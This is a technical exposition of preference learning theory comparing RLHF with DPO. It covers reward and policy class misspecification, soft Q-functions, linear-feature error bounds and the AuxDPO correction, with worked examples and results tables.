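If policy optimisation is exact for every reward in R_sim, this cannot happen and both assumptions hold. Each policy in Π(R_sim) then has an implicit reward equal, up to constants, to the reward it was optimised for. Each reward therefore has the same likelihood as its policy, so the best-fitting policy is the one optimised for the best-fitting reward. Language models do not meet this condition exactly, so the theorem is an idealisation for them.

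### Where a gain could come from

The proof does not rely on the rewards being simple, so the theorem also holds for a subset of very complicated rewards or a subset drawn at random. It also does not determine whether RLHF beats DPO, which maximises the likelihood over the whole policy class. The smaller search helps only if some simple reward comes close to people's actual preferences and training needs fewer comparisons to find simple rewards than complicated ones.

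A standard bound illustrates the second condition. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for a finite class of F candidate preference models, one of which is correct. After n comparisons, the average squared Hellinger distance between the best-fitting candidate's predicted choice probabilities and the true ones is at most 2 log(F/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 5%, a class of 10⁶ candidates needs about an eighth as many comparisons as a class of 10⁶⁰ for the same guarantee. But if the smaller class omits the correct model, the guarantee no longer applies, and the developer again faces the kind of loss that more data cannot remove.

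In 2000, Ng and Russell made the classical case for learning rewards first in robots and other agents. They assumed that the reward class was much smaller than the policy class. In RLHF the two networks are often the same size, so counting the functions each can represent shows no advantage for either. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on the observation that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions when simple functions fit the data. Proposed explanations include a bias of gradient descent towards solutions with small weights. Their hypothesis requires reward models to have this tendency, whatever its cause.

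Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the explicit reward model is simpler than the implicit one. They flipped preference labels at random and trained both kinds of model on them, using the same backbone and optimisation settings. The implicit model memorised the random labels completely, while the explicit one stayed at chance, so the explicit model behaves like a much smaller class. This supports the hypothesis, but it also weakens the premise that the classes in the summarisation experiment matched. The explicit model scores a response using one weight for each of the d numbers in the network's final internal vector. The implicit model uses the full output layer, which has d weights for every token in the vocabulary, and adds up a term for each token of the response.

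In learning theory terms, RLHF on this account does proper learning, meaning that it searches only the class that contains the target, whereas DPO does improper learning by searching a larger class. A larger class is sometimes computationally easier to search, but searching it usually takes more data, and comparisons are the scarce resource in RLHF. RLHF's advantage should therefore disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the policy without a reward model. So far the gap has stayed constant at 10 to 12 points, and Swamy and colleagues infer that 93,000 comparisons are still far too few.

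### Why the policy is harder to learn

An optimal policy can be harder to learn than its reward, even though the two match one to one, up to constants. A language model writes one token at a time, so to produce the optimal distribution over whole responses, it must choose each token in light of everything that could follow.

The function it needs is the soft Q-function. For a response that has begun with a certain string of tokens, define

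q(x, beginning) = β log E[ exp( r(x,y)/β ) ],

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy would complete the response. For a finished response, q is just the reward. The optimal policy chooses the next token with probability proportional to π_ref(token) × exp(q/β), where q is the value after adding that token. The function is "soft" because it blends the rewards of all completions, with most weight on the best ones when β is small.

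Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The second is either a good ending, with reward 1, or a bad ending, with reward 0. The reference policy finds the good ending 1% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. The reward model can ignore the first token. But at β = 0.1 the soft Q-function is 0.54 after A and 0.93 after B, so the optimal policy starts with B about 50 times as often as with A. The policy must therefore encode how often the reference policy finds the good ending after each first token.

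The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so DPO has to fit all of this at once.

| Response | Reward | Implicit reward of first token | Implicit reward of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 1 | −0.32 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| B, good ending | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| A, bad ending | 0 | −0.32 | −0.54 | −0.86 |
| B, bad ending | 0 | 0.07 | −0.93 | −0.86 |

The totals equal the reward minus a constant of 0.86. An explicit reward model learns the two numbers in the second column. A policy that fits the same preferences has to get six different token values right, and each depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, a reward model can learn what counts as success in a maze from a few routes that reach the exit without passing through a wall, but a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell.

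RLHF also has to learn the soft Q-function, because its second stage must produce the policy. But it learns the function from the reward model's scores, and a developer can generate as many of these as the computing budget allows, whereas DPO has to learn it from human comparisons.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, reach the same diagnosis without relying on any claim that neural networks prefer simple functions. They note that when the reward and the policy both use linear scores of whole responses, they need equally many comparisons. A difference can arise when the policy has to work token by token, and they prove one for a two-token task with a sparse reward. They also trained explicit and implicit reward models using GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of helpfulness or safety. The explicit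 model did better than the implicit one as the number of comparisons fell.

### Taking the gap away

If a generation–verification gap causes the online advantage, removing the gap should remove the advantage. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they made generation easier by asking for two-word summaries, with at most five tokens instead of 53. Such short responses require almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries and chose between them. Online training then improved on offline DPO by about one point at most.

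Next they made the reward more complicated by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. The simplest exact judge for this score has to store the reference summary for every post, and copying from that list would produce summaries with perfect scores, so judging is as hard as generating. Online training gave no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, which shows there was still room to improve.

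These are the most telling results in the paper, because the researchers predicted them from the hypothesis before running the experiments. But each has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to do better. And a reward model cannot deduce from a post which words one particular person used to summarise it, so the learned reward model may have been poor, which would remove the online advantage whether or not judging and generating are equally complex.

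Best-of-N tests suggest that judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as models of the policy's size, and much larger ones did no better. Judging mathematical answers seems harder. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers. The training barely improved its judgement, and using the trained model as the reward model did not improve the policy. The same training raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge by 10%. Even when answers are easier to check than to find, checking them may be too hard for a small model.

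Two other results bear on the hypothesis less directly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons of a model's outputs to train it in areas without checkable answers. The trained model's win rate against the original rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. A gap that widens with scale would produce this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if larger models generally learn more from training. *ReSyn* (2026) had a language model invent reasoning problems and write programs to check the answers. Training on these problems raised scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, by about 14%, compared with 4% when the model wrote out the answers without using code. But a variant that used code and matched answers also gained about 14%, so the improvement may come from the code rather than the checking.

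### Judging without being able to generate

The sharpest challenge is *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It accepts that implicit reward models usually rank responses less accurately than explicit ones, but rejects the explanation that they must learn to generate good responses in order to recognise them.

Their proof uses the closed form. Suppose every correct response gets a reward of δ and every incorrect one gets zero. The optimal policy for this reward has an implicit reward that separates correct from incorrect responses perfectly, with a margin of δ. But because the reward is bounded, the policy is at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as the reference policy to produce a correct response. If δ = 1, β = 0.1 and the reference policy produces a correct response once in 10³⁰ attempts, the new policy still has practically no chance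 of producing one.

An experiment by Razin and colleagues on Hamiltonian cycles supports this. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The researchers used Pythia 1B to train an implicit and an explicit reward model to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. On new networks, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%, but the policy behind the implicit model generated no correct routes.

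This removes one piece of support for the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues, who say it predicts the lower accuracy of implicit rewards. It weakens the argument about the soft Q-function less. With a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.1, q stays close to zero until the reference policy's chance of success rises to around e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. When success is far rarer than that, the optimal policy hardly needs to look ahead early in a response. Looking ahead mattered much more in the two-token example, where the chances were 1% and 50%. Summarisation is probably closer to that example, since the reference policy often writes a decent summary. Razin and colleagues' objection concerns the accuracy of the reward models, and they allow that generation–verification gaps may explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO.

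They have another explanation for that. An explicit reward model scores the internal vector that the network computes from the whole prompt and response. When training raises the score of one response, it also raises the scores of responses with similar vectors, which tend to have similar meanings. An implicit reward model raises a response's score by making its exact tokens more probable. Since the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one, other tokens become less probable, including synonyms. A paraphrase of a good response can therefore lose reward.

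They tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Both kinds of model learned to prefer four ways of agreeing to four ways of disagreeing, with perfect accuracy. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models remained perfectly accurate, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Results were more mixed on ordinary preference data, in tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

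| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

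The third row shows that, after training on chat, implicit reward models were ten points more accurate than explicit ones on mathematics and code, so explicit models are not better in every setting. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The hypothesis that explicit models do better because they learn simpler functions does not make this result easier to explain.

Both accounts can be partly true, and the ROUGE-L experiment cannot distinguish them. ROUGE-L depends on exact words, so a model that relies on exact words is at no disadvantage, and the online advantage should vanish on either account. Very short responses are a better test. When a response is a single token, there are no later tokens to look ahead to, so the soft Q-function is just the reward. But Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with fixed internal vectors, that an implicit reward model trained on one-token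 responses does no better than chance on tokens absent from its training data, while an explicit one can still succeed. If reliance on exact tokens were the main handicap, offline DPO should have performed worse on two-word summaries too. It lost almost nothing there, which favours the look-ahead account, unless most of the words that mattered in the test had already appeared in training.

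## Rewards that are linear in fixed features

A developer who freezes a reward model's network and trains only its scoring layer is searching the linear reward class

R = { r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y) : θ is any list of d weights }.

As before, φ(x,y) is a fixed list of d features, and the reward θ·φ(x,y) is their weighted sum. Theorists favour this class because fitting it is logistic regression, whose error rates are well understood.

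### The policies it reaches

Putting θ·φ into the closed form gives the reachable policies:

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( θ·φ(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

These are called log-linear policies, because log(π_θ/π_ref) is linear in the features, up to a constant for each prompt. The family has at most d free parameters, however many prompts there are, while an unrestricted policy has nearly as many as there are prompt-response pairs. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out and doesn't affect the policy.

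If the weights can take any size, RLHF can reach the same family of policies at every β. Capping the weights restores the limits that apply to bounded rewards.

Because all prompts share the same weights, the class excludes many policies that treat prompts differently. Suppose the only feature is length. If training doubles the odds of a 200-word answer against a 100-word one, relative to the reference policy, it does so for every prompt. It cannot lengthen answers to hard questions and shorten answers to simple ones unless φ also contains a feature that combines length with difficulty. It also cannot favour medium lengths, because 300-word answers gain on 200-word answers by the same factor of two. Adding squared length as a feature would allow it to favour medium lengths.

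To find the best member of the family, differentiate the regularised value of π_θ with respect to θ. For one prompt, the gradient is

(1/β) Cov( φ, r − θ·φ ),

where r is the true reward and the covariance is over responses from π_θ. At the best reachable policy this is zero on average over prompts. The part of the true reward that θ·φ misses is then uncorrelated with every feature. So the best weights are those of a least-squares regression of the true reward on the features, with a constant for each prompt and with responses drawn from the policy that those weights produce.

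### Leaving out correctness

Suppose people care only about whether an answer is right, and choose a right answer over a wrong one 90% of the time. The true reward is then ln 9 (about 2.20) for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward model has a single feature, which is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones. On hard questions, the reference policy gives long and short answers equally often, and 80% of its long answers are right, compared with 20% of its short ones.

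Training can change how often the policy gives long answers, but 80% of those long answers will be right whatever the weight. Accuracy on these questions cannot exceed 80% with any amount of data or any choice of β.

Now let people compare pairs of answers drawn from the reference policy. Pairs of equal length have no effect on the fit. When one answer is long and the other short, only the long one is right in 64% of cases, only the short one in 4%, and they are equally good in the remaining 32%. People therefore choose the long answer in

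0.64 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 74%

of these pairs, and the fit gives length a weight of ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. Length has no effect on anyone's choice, but it picks up part of the credit for correctness because the two go together. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

On hard questions, it is useful to reward length for its correlation with correctness. At β = 1, training raises the regularised value from 1.10 to 1.29, about two-fifths of the gain that an unrestricted reward would allow. Rewarding length becomes a problem where the correlation changes. Suppose that on simple questions 80% of the short answers are right and only 20% of the long ones, and that the developer collected comparisons only on hard questions.

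| Policy | Long answers | Right, hard questions | Right, simple questions | Right, unrestricted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 50% | – |
| Fitted, β = 1 | 74% | 64% | 36% | 90% |
| Fitted, β = 0.5 | 89% | 73% | 27% | 99% |
| Fitted, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 80% | 20% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the developer collects half the comparisons on hard questions and half on simple ones. People choose the long answer in 74% of the mixed pairs on hard questions and 26% on simple ones. These average to 50%, so the fitted weight on length is zero and training leaves the reference policy unchanged. If the developer instead adds a feature for correctness, the class contains the true reward. With enough comparisons, the fit gives correctness a weight of ln 9 and length a weight of zero, and the correctness weight learned from hard questions also applies to simple ones.

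### Error bounds for RLHF and DPO

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound both the error that more comparisons remove and the error that remains. The sets of prompts and responses are finite, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are linear in d_R features, φ. Policies give each response a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x,y)), where ψ is a separate list of d_P features. This policy class has no built-in factor for the reference policy, so the analysis assumes that the reference policy is also log-linear in ψ. If the reward features are also weighted sums of the policy features, and the limit on the size of θ is loose enough, the policy class contains the regularised optimum.

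Policies are judged here by expected true reward alone, without the KL penalty. Both methods optimise an objective that includes the penalty, which lowers their expected true reward by at most β times the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from the reference policy.

The table omits this factor, along with constants and logarithms. Here n is the number of comparisons, and ε is the largest error of the linear reward closest to the true one.

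| Source of error | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Limited comparisons | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| True reward outside the class | 2ε | the smaller of 2ε and a multiple of β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) |

In the last cell, π* is the regularised optimum and π_θ* is its best log-linear approximation. The bounds for limited comparisons also include a factor that grows when the compared responses rarely differ in some feature.

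If the true reward is in the class and both methods use d features, the bounds cross at about n = d/β². For 1,000 features and β = 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF seems better with fewer comparisons and DPO with many more, but that is doubtful when the numbers of features are equal. If the reward features are weighted sums of the policy features, and both sets are the same size with no redundant features, then weighted sums of either set give the same functions. RLHF and DPO then fit the same function to the same choices and end at the same policy, apart from any effect of the limits on the weights, so the difference between the bounds must come from the proofs. The squared-error bound that Wu and colleagues prove supports this explanation, since it implies a rate of about d_R/(βn) for RLHF too when the comparisons cover the features well.

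The comparison is more informative when d_P is much larger than d_R, because DPO then has more weights to estimate from the same data. In this analysis, DPO also cannot use a β close to zero, because its error contains the term d_P/(βn). The best β for DPO is about √(d_P/n), which reduces the error to √(d_P/n). RLHF can take β to zero, because it fits the reward without using β and the measure excludes the penalty.

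### The error that stays

The 2ε for RLHF is the sum of two errors. Replacing the true reward with a function within ε of it changes the value of any policy by at most ε. The replacement may therefore overstate the value of the policy that is optimal under it by ε and understate the value of the truly optimal policy by ε. Neither error depends on n, so more comparisons do not reduce the 2ε.

The argument assumes that the fitted reward approaches the closest linear reward, but it may not. Suppose three responses have feature values 0, 0.01 and 1 and true rewards 0, 0.01 and 0. A weight of zero is wrong by at most 0.01, so 2ε is at most 0.02. But if people compare only the first two responses, the best-fitting weight is 1, which gives the third response a reward of 1 instead of 0. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the loss of regularised value is 0.12. So 2ε is a reasonable guide to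 the loss only if the comparisons cover the features well.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues let β shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The term β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) then tends to zero as n grows, as long as the divergence stays bounded. The error from limited comparisons becomes d_P/√n, which also tends to zero, as does the loss caused by the penalty. Shrinking β does not fix RLHF in the same way, because its reward model is already wrong before β is used.

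This advantage depends on the policy features including what the reward features omit. For this part of the analysis, the paper assumes that π* is log-linear, which makes the divergence zero. In the length example, ψ would have to record correctness even though φ does not. DPO's success would then be expected, because it would be searching a class that contains its target and RLHF would not.

If both feature lists omit correctness, shrinking β does not help, because π* concentrates on right answers as β falls and the log-linear policy cannot match it. On the hard questions, the divergence of the best reachable policy from π* rises from 0.31 at β = 1 to 4.4 at β = 0.1. Multiplied by β, the divergence still rises, from 0.31 to 0.44. A fixed limit on the policy's weights causes a similar problem, since matching π* requires weights that grow like 1/β.

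Shrinking β also changes the objective, because the regularised value includes β. A policy trained with a smaller β is generally not the best one at the original β. Shi and colleagues, who compare RLHF and DPO when either or both classes are misspecified, use the regularised value because it is the objective of both methods.

### When only a few features matter

A narrower class can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the developer measures d features but only k of them affect people's choices. A developer who knows this can search only the lists of weights with at most k non-zero entries. There are at most d^k ways to choose the k features, and the logarithm of d^k is k log d. The number of comparisons needed should therefore grow with k log d instead of d, by the kind of counting argument that bounds the error for a finite class. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter,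 k log d is about 69.

The two-token task of Shi and colleagues shows how DPO can miss this saving. The policy chooses token a and then token b, and the true reward is

r(a,b) = β [ s·φ(a) + φ₁(a,b) ].

The list s has only k non-zero entries, and φ₁ is the first feature of the pair. They design that feature so that

φ₁(a,b) = φ₁(b) + w·φ(a),

where nearly all the entries of w may be non-zero.

The reward model has to learn only the sparse list s, not w, because the term w·φ(a) is already inside the feature φ₁(a,b). But this term doesn't help the policy choose b, since it is the same for every candidate and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The policy therefore has to account for it earlier, when choosing a.

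The soft Q-function makes this exact. The reference policy in the construction picks b without regard to a, so averaging over b gives

q(a)/β = s·φ(a) + w·φ(a) + constant.

The policy's weights for the first token must therefore be s + w. With four features, if s is (2, 0, 0, 0) and w is (0.3, −0.5, 0.8, 0.4), the reward model has to learn only one non-zero weight, while the policy has to learn all four in (2.3, −0.5, 0.8, 0.4).

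Shi and colleagues measure error as the squared mistake in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the compared pairs. Reward learning restricted to k non-zero weights has an error of order k log d / n, while maximum likelihood for DPO has an error of order d/n. They prove that no other estimator of the DPO model does better in the worst case. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the DPO error is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants.

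### What the two-token proof assumes

The construction is artificial. Both learners are given the correct weights for the second token. Every response in the comparisons repeats its first token, so people choose between responses such as "aa" and "cc". The comparisons also vary about equally in every direction of the feature space. The theorems cover only two-token responses, although Shi and colleagues expect the same mechanism to work in longer ones.

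The lower bound for DPO also treats w as unknown, even though w is part of the feature map that the reward model uses. A DPO learner that worked out w from the features could search for weights that differ from w in only k coordinates, and it would recover the k log d / n rate. Standard DPO doesn't do this, so the result shows a weakness of the standard method, not a limit on all methods that don't use a reward model.

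The lower bound holds only once n exceeds roughly d² log d, or about 7 million comparisons for 1,000 features. The k log d / n rate requires a search over all choices of k features, which quickly becomes infeasible. The practical alternative penalizes the total size of the weights, and its guaranteed error is of order √(k log d / n). This is larger than d/n at every n where the lower bound applies, so the theorem does not establish an advantage over DPO for the practical method, although the method may do better than its guarantee.

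A similar result holds for regularised value. RLHF with the exhaustive search loses at most about √(k d log d / n), and DPO loses at least about d²/n in the worst case. The DPO bound falls faster as n grows, and the two bounds are equal near n = d³/(k log d). For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, RLHF's proven advantage runs from about 7 million to about 14 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

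How much sparsity could help in practice depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite Yao, He and Gastpar, who found that an effective reward model on top of frozen features used between 4.2% and 7.5% of them. For a network with 4,096 features, d would then be 1.6 to 2.9 times as large as k log d. That would usefully reduce the number of human labels needed, but by a much smaller factor than in the example with 10 features in 1,000. A developer who sets k too low loses this benefit, because the class then omits features that matter.

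### New prompts

The developer has a limited number of training prompts as well as comparisons, and wants the policy to do well on other prompts. Li and colleagues analyse this problem for log-linear policies. They assume that the true reward is linear, θ*·φ, and that its exact value is available for every response to the training prompts, so it does not have to be learned.

Under those assumptions, the gradient formula becomes simple. At β = 1, which they adopt by rescaling the reward, the gradient on the training prompts is

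V(θ)(θ* − θ),

where V(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features over responses from π_θ, averaged over the prompts. If the responses vary in every direction of the feature space, this matrix is invertible and the gradient is zero only at θ*. Training then recovers the true weights exactly from a finite number of prompts. One prompt can be enough if its responses differ in enough ways, because the rewards contain no noise.

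Real prompts may leave some directions uncovered. Li and colleagues handle this case by assuming that the part of any feature vector outside the covered directions shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is now the number of prompts. They prove that the loss of regularised value on new prompts is then of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The loss followed this rate in simulations with 24 and 32 features.

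The constant in the bound depends on the number of features, although the bound is described as independent of it. The constant grows as the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of V shrinks. The features have bounded length, so their total variance is bounded, and if it is spread over m directions, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is at most that total divided by m. The loss bound therefore grows at least like √(m/n). The bound also becomes much weaker at small β, where the policy gives nearly the same response every time and the features hardly vary.

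The bounds for gradient-based training allow even slower convergence. About n² steps of ordinary gradient ascent are enough to match the 1/√n rate, as are about n⁴ steps of the stochastic version, which uses one prompt per step. With 1,000 prompts, that is a million steps for ordinary gradient ascent and a trillion for the stochastic version. These are upper bounds, and actual training may need far fewer steps.

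Exact rewards would remove one of the errors in the length example. Training on the true rewards of hard questions would give length its regression weight, the difference in average true reward between long and short answers. That weight is 0.6 × ln 9, or 1.32, compared with 1.05 from fitting people's choices. At β = 1, accuracy on hard questions would rise from 64% to 67%, but the ceiling would still be 80%.

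## When the policy network doubles as the reward model

In the linear examples, the developer chose the features and could have added a missing one. With DPO, the policy network determines the reward class instead, which contains only the implicit rewards of policies that the network can represent.

### The implicit reward class

Write π_θ for the policy that the network computes with weights θ. The implicit reward class is

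{ β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) : θ is any setting of the weights }.

By the reachability test, DPO's reward class can reach exactly the policies the network can represent. The true reward therefore lies in the class, up to a per-prompt constant, if and only if the network can represent π*.

An unrestricted reward is a list of m numbers, one for each pair of prompt and response. The implicit reward class of a network with d weights is a surface of at most d dimensions inside the m-dimensional space of all such lists. Since d is far smaller than m, Gopalan and colleagues treat misspecification as the normal case.

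Their analysis zooms in on the surface near the reference policy. If θ₀ denotes the reference weights, then for small changes

β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ≈ β ∇log π_ref(y|x) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇log π_ref measures how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of the response. Close to its starting point, DPO therefore fits a linear reward with these d sensitivities as its features. If no small change to the weights can raise the log-probability of one response without also raising that of another, the class cannot reward the first without also rewarding the second, just as the length feature could not separate answers of equal length. The linear approximation improves as β grows, because a large β keeps the policy near the reference.

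### What DPO fits

Suppose people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability p, and the policy's implicit reward predicts a probability q. With many comparisons of this pair, the average lost log-likelihood is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice itself and does not depend on the weights. DPO therefore minimises

Σ n(x,y₁,y₂) KL(p ‖ q),

where n counts how often people compared each pair. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a weighted KL projection of the true reward onto the implicit reward class.

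As in the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the comparison counts affect the result only when the class does not contain the true reward. Two-stage RLHF with the exact true reward does not use these counts to choose its policy.

### How the best response can lose probability

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The network has a single weight θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes it uniform.

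Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are βθ, −βθ and 0. The implicit reward of y₃ is therefore always halfway between the other two, although its true reward is the lowest of the three. To raise the best response, y₂, above y₃, training has to make θ negative, which puts y₁ below y₃.

Now suppose people compare y₁ with y₃ 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times. They choose y₁ over y₃ 73% of the time, which the network can fit only with a positive θ. DPO gives θ = 0.40, which lowers the probability of the best response from 33% to 21% and the average reward from 1.00 to 0.90. The calculation uses exact choice rates and exact optimisation, so neither noise nor a poor optimiser caused these drops.

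The table shows the results at β = 1. AuxDPO is the correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose.

| Policy | θ | y₁ (reward 1) | y₂ (reward 2) | y₃ (reward 0) | Average true reward | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly y₁ against y₃ | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
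| AuxDPO, either mix | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Best the network can represent | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 | 1.15 |

When people compare all three pairs equally often, DPO moves in the right direction. If they compare y₁ with y₂ as often as y₂ with y₃, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons of y₁ with y₃ outnumber each of those by more than about 3.6 to one. Two variants of DPO, IPO and DPOP, also moved in the wrong direction on the unbalanced mix, though less far, ending at θ = 0.10.

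Pairs drawn at random from this uniform reference policy would be balanced, so the reversal requires comparisons from another source. Many preference datasets do contain responses from other models. According to the summary of a talk by Gopalan (2025), *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, the failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the training data.

### The guarantee for two-stage RLHF

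Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage RLHF, which they say can never lower the average reward. The network can represent the reference policy, which has no KL penalty, so that policy's regularised value equals its average reward. The best policy in the class has a regularised value at least as high. Its average reward therefore exceeds the reference policy's by at least β times its KL divergence from the reference.

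That argument requires the reward model to recover the true reward, an assumption Gopalan and colleagues state only in passing. A reward model that can score each of the three responses independently would recover it from either mix, given enough comparisons. A reward model that also had to score y₃ halfway between the other two would not recover the true reward. It would fit scores of 0.40, −0.40 and 0 to the unbalanced mix, and the second stage would return the same bad policy as DPO. The example shows the harm of a restricted reward class, and an explicit reward model avoids that harm only if its own class lacks the restriction that causes it.

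### The AuxDPO correction

AuxDPO enlarges the reward class during training without enlarging the network. It relies on the regression result for linear rewards, which says that at the best reachable policy, the part of the true reward that the class misses is uncorrelated with every feature. Here the features are the sensitivities ∇log π_ref, and at large β the responses come from nearly the reference policy. The true reward then splits into two parts, up to a constant for each prompt:

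r(x,y) = β ∇log π_ref(y|x) · (θ* − θ₀) + δ(x,y), with E[ δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0.

θ* denotes the weights that two-stage RLHF would find if given the true reward. The average is over prompts and responses from the reference policy.

AuxDPO fits both parts. It gives each response an extra score δ, adds δ to the implicit reward in the DPO likelihood, and adjusts θ and δ together subject to the constraint on the right. The developer discards δ after training. Since the two parts can add up to any reward, the enlarged class contains the true reward. The fit can then match every choice rate, and the comparison counts no longer affect the result.

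In the three-response example, the constraint forces y₁ and y₂ to have the same extra score but lets y₃'s vary freely. Comparisons involving y₃ therefore determine only its extra score, and the comparison between y₁ and y₂ alone determines the weight θ. The true gap between y₁ and y₂ is −1, so 2βθ = −1 and θ = −0.50 for both mixes.

At β = 1, AuxDPO's weight is better than DPO's but differs from the best weight, −1.00, because the theory holds only for large β. At β = 10, AuxDPO's weight is within about 5% of the best one. Developers often use β = 0.1, where the theory guarantees nothing.

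Moving to language models adds a second gap. In the theory, δ has an entry for every possible response, far more than the d equations that make up the constraint, so many values of δ satisfy it. The implementation stores only two entries for each of the n comparisons, and in the experiments d was in the billions, much larger than 2n. If the gradients of the responses are linearly independent, only δ = 0 then satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. To avoid this, the implementation adds a small term that favours larger values of δ. For large models, it also replaces the exact constraint with a penalty computed on each batch. The method that Gopalan and colleagues tested on full language models therefore probably violates the constraint on which the proof depends.

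### How AuxDPO performed

They compared AuxDPO with DPO on three models and two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with better and worse responses. In one setting, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on the benchmarks. A model scored a point when it gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model before training.

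| Model | Benchmark | DPO, trained on benchmark | AuxDPO, trained on benchmark | DPO, trained on UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
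| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO outperformed DPO in all 12 comparisons, with the largest differences on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback. The researchers also had Llama 3.1 8B write out answers to the MMLU-Pro questions. It got 25.4% right before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Of the ten subjects they list, DPO lowered accuracy in five, including law and history, and AuxDPO raised it in all ten.

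In a further test, they froze part of the network to make the policy class smaller. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained only the last block or a small adapter inside it. This fits the misspecification account, because the implicit reward class is narrowest in those cases. But the language-model experiments include no two-stage RLHF run, so they do not show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it is supposed to approximate. AuxDPO also needs more memory than DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, it used 82 GiB on most of them, while DPO used at most 29 GiB.

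### Four combinations of reward and policy class

Gopalan and colleagues assume a given quality for the reward model. Shi and colleagues let both the reward and policy classes vary and ask which method reaches the higher regularised value. They assume unlimited comparisons, exact optimisation and pairs drawn from the reference policy, which rules out the lopsided counts of the previous example.

In their comparison, RLHF ends at the best policy the network can represent for the reward it fitted. DPO ends at the best policy for its implicit reward, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also proves this. The methods therefore differ only in which reward they fit.

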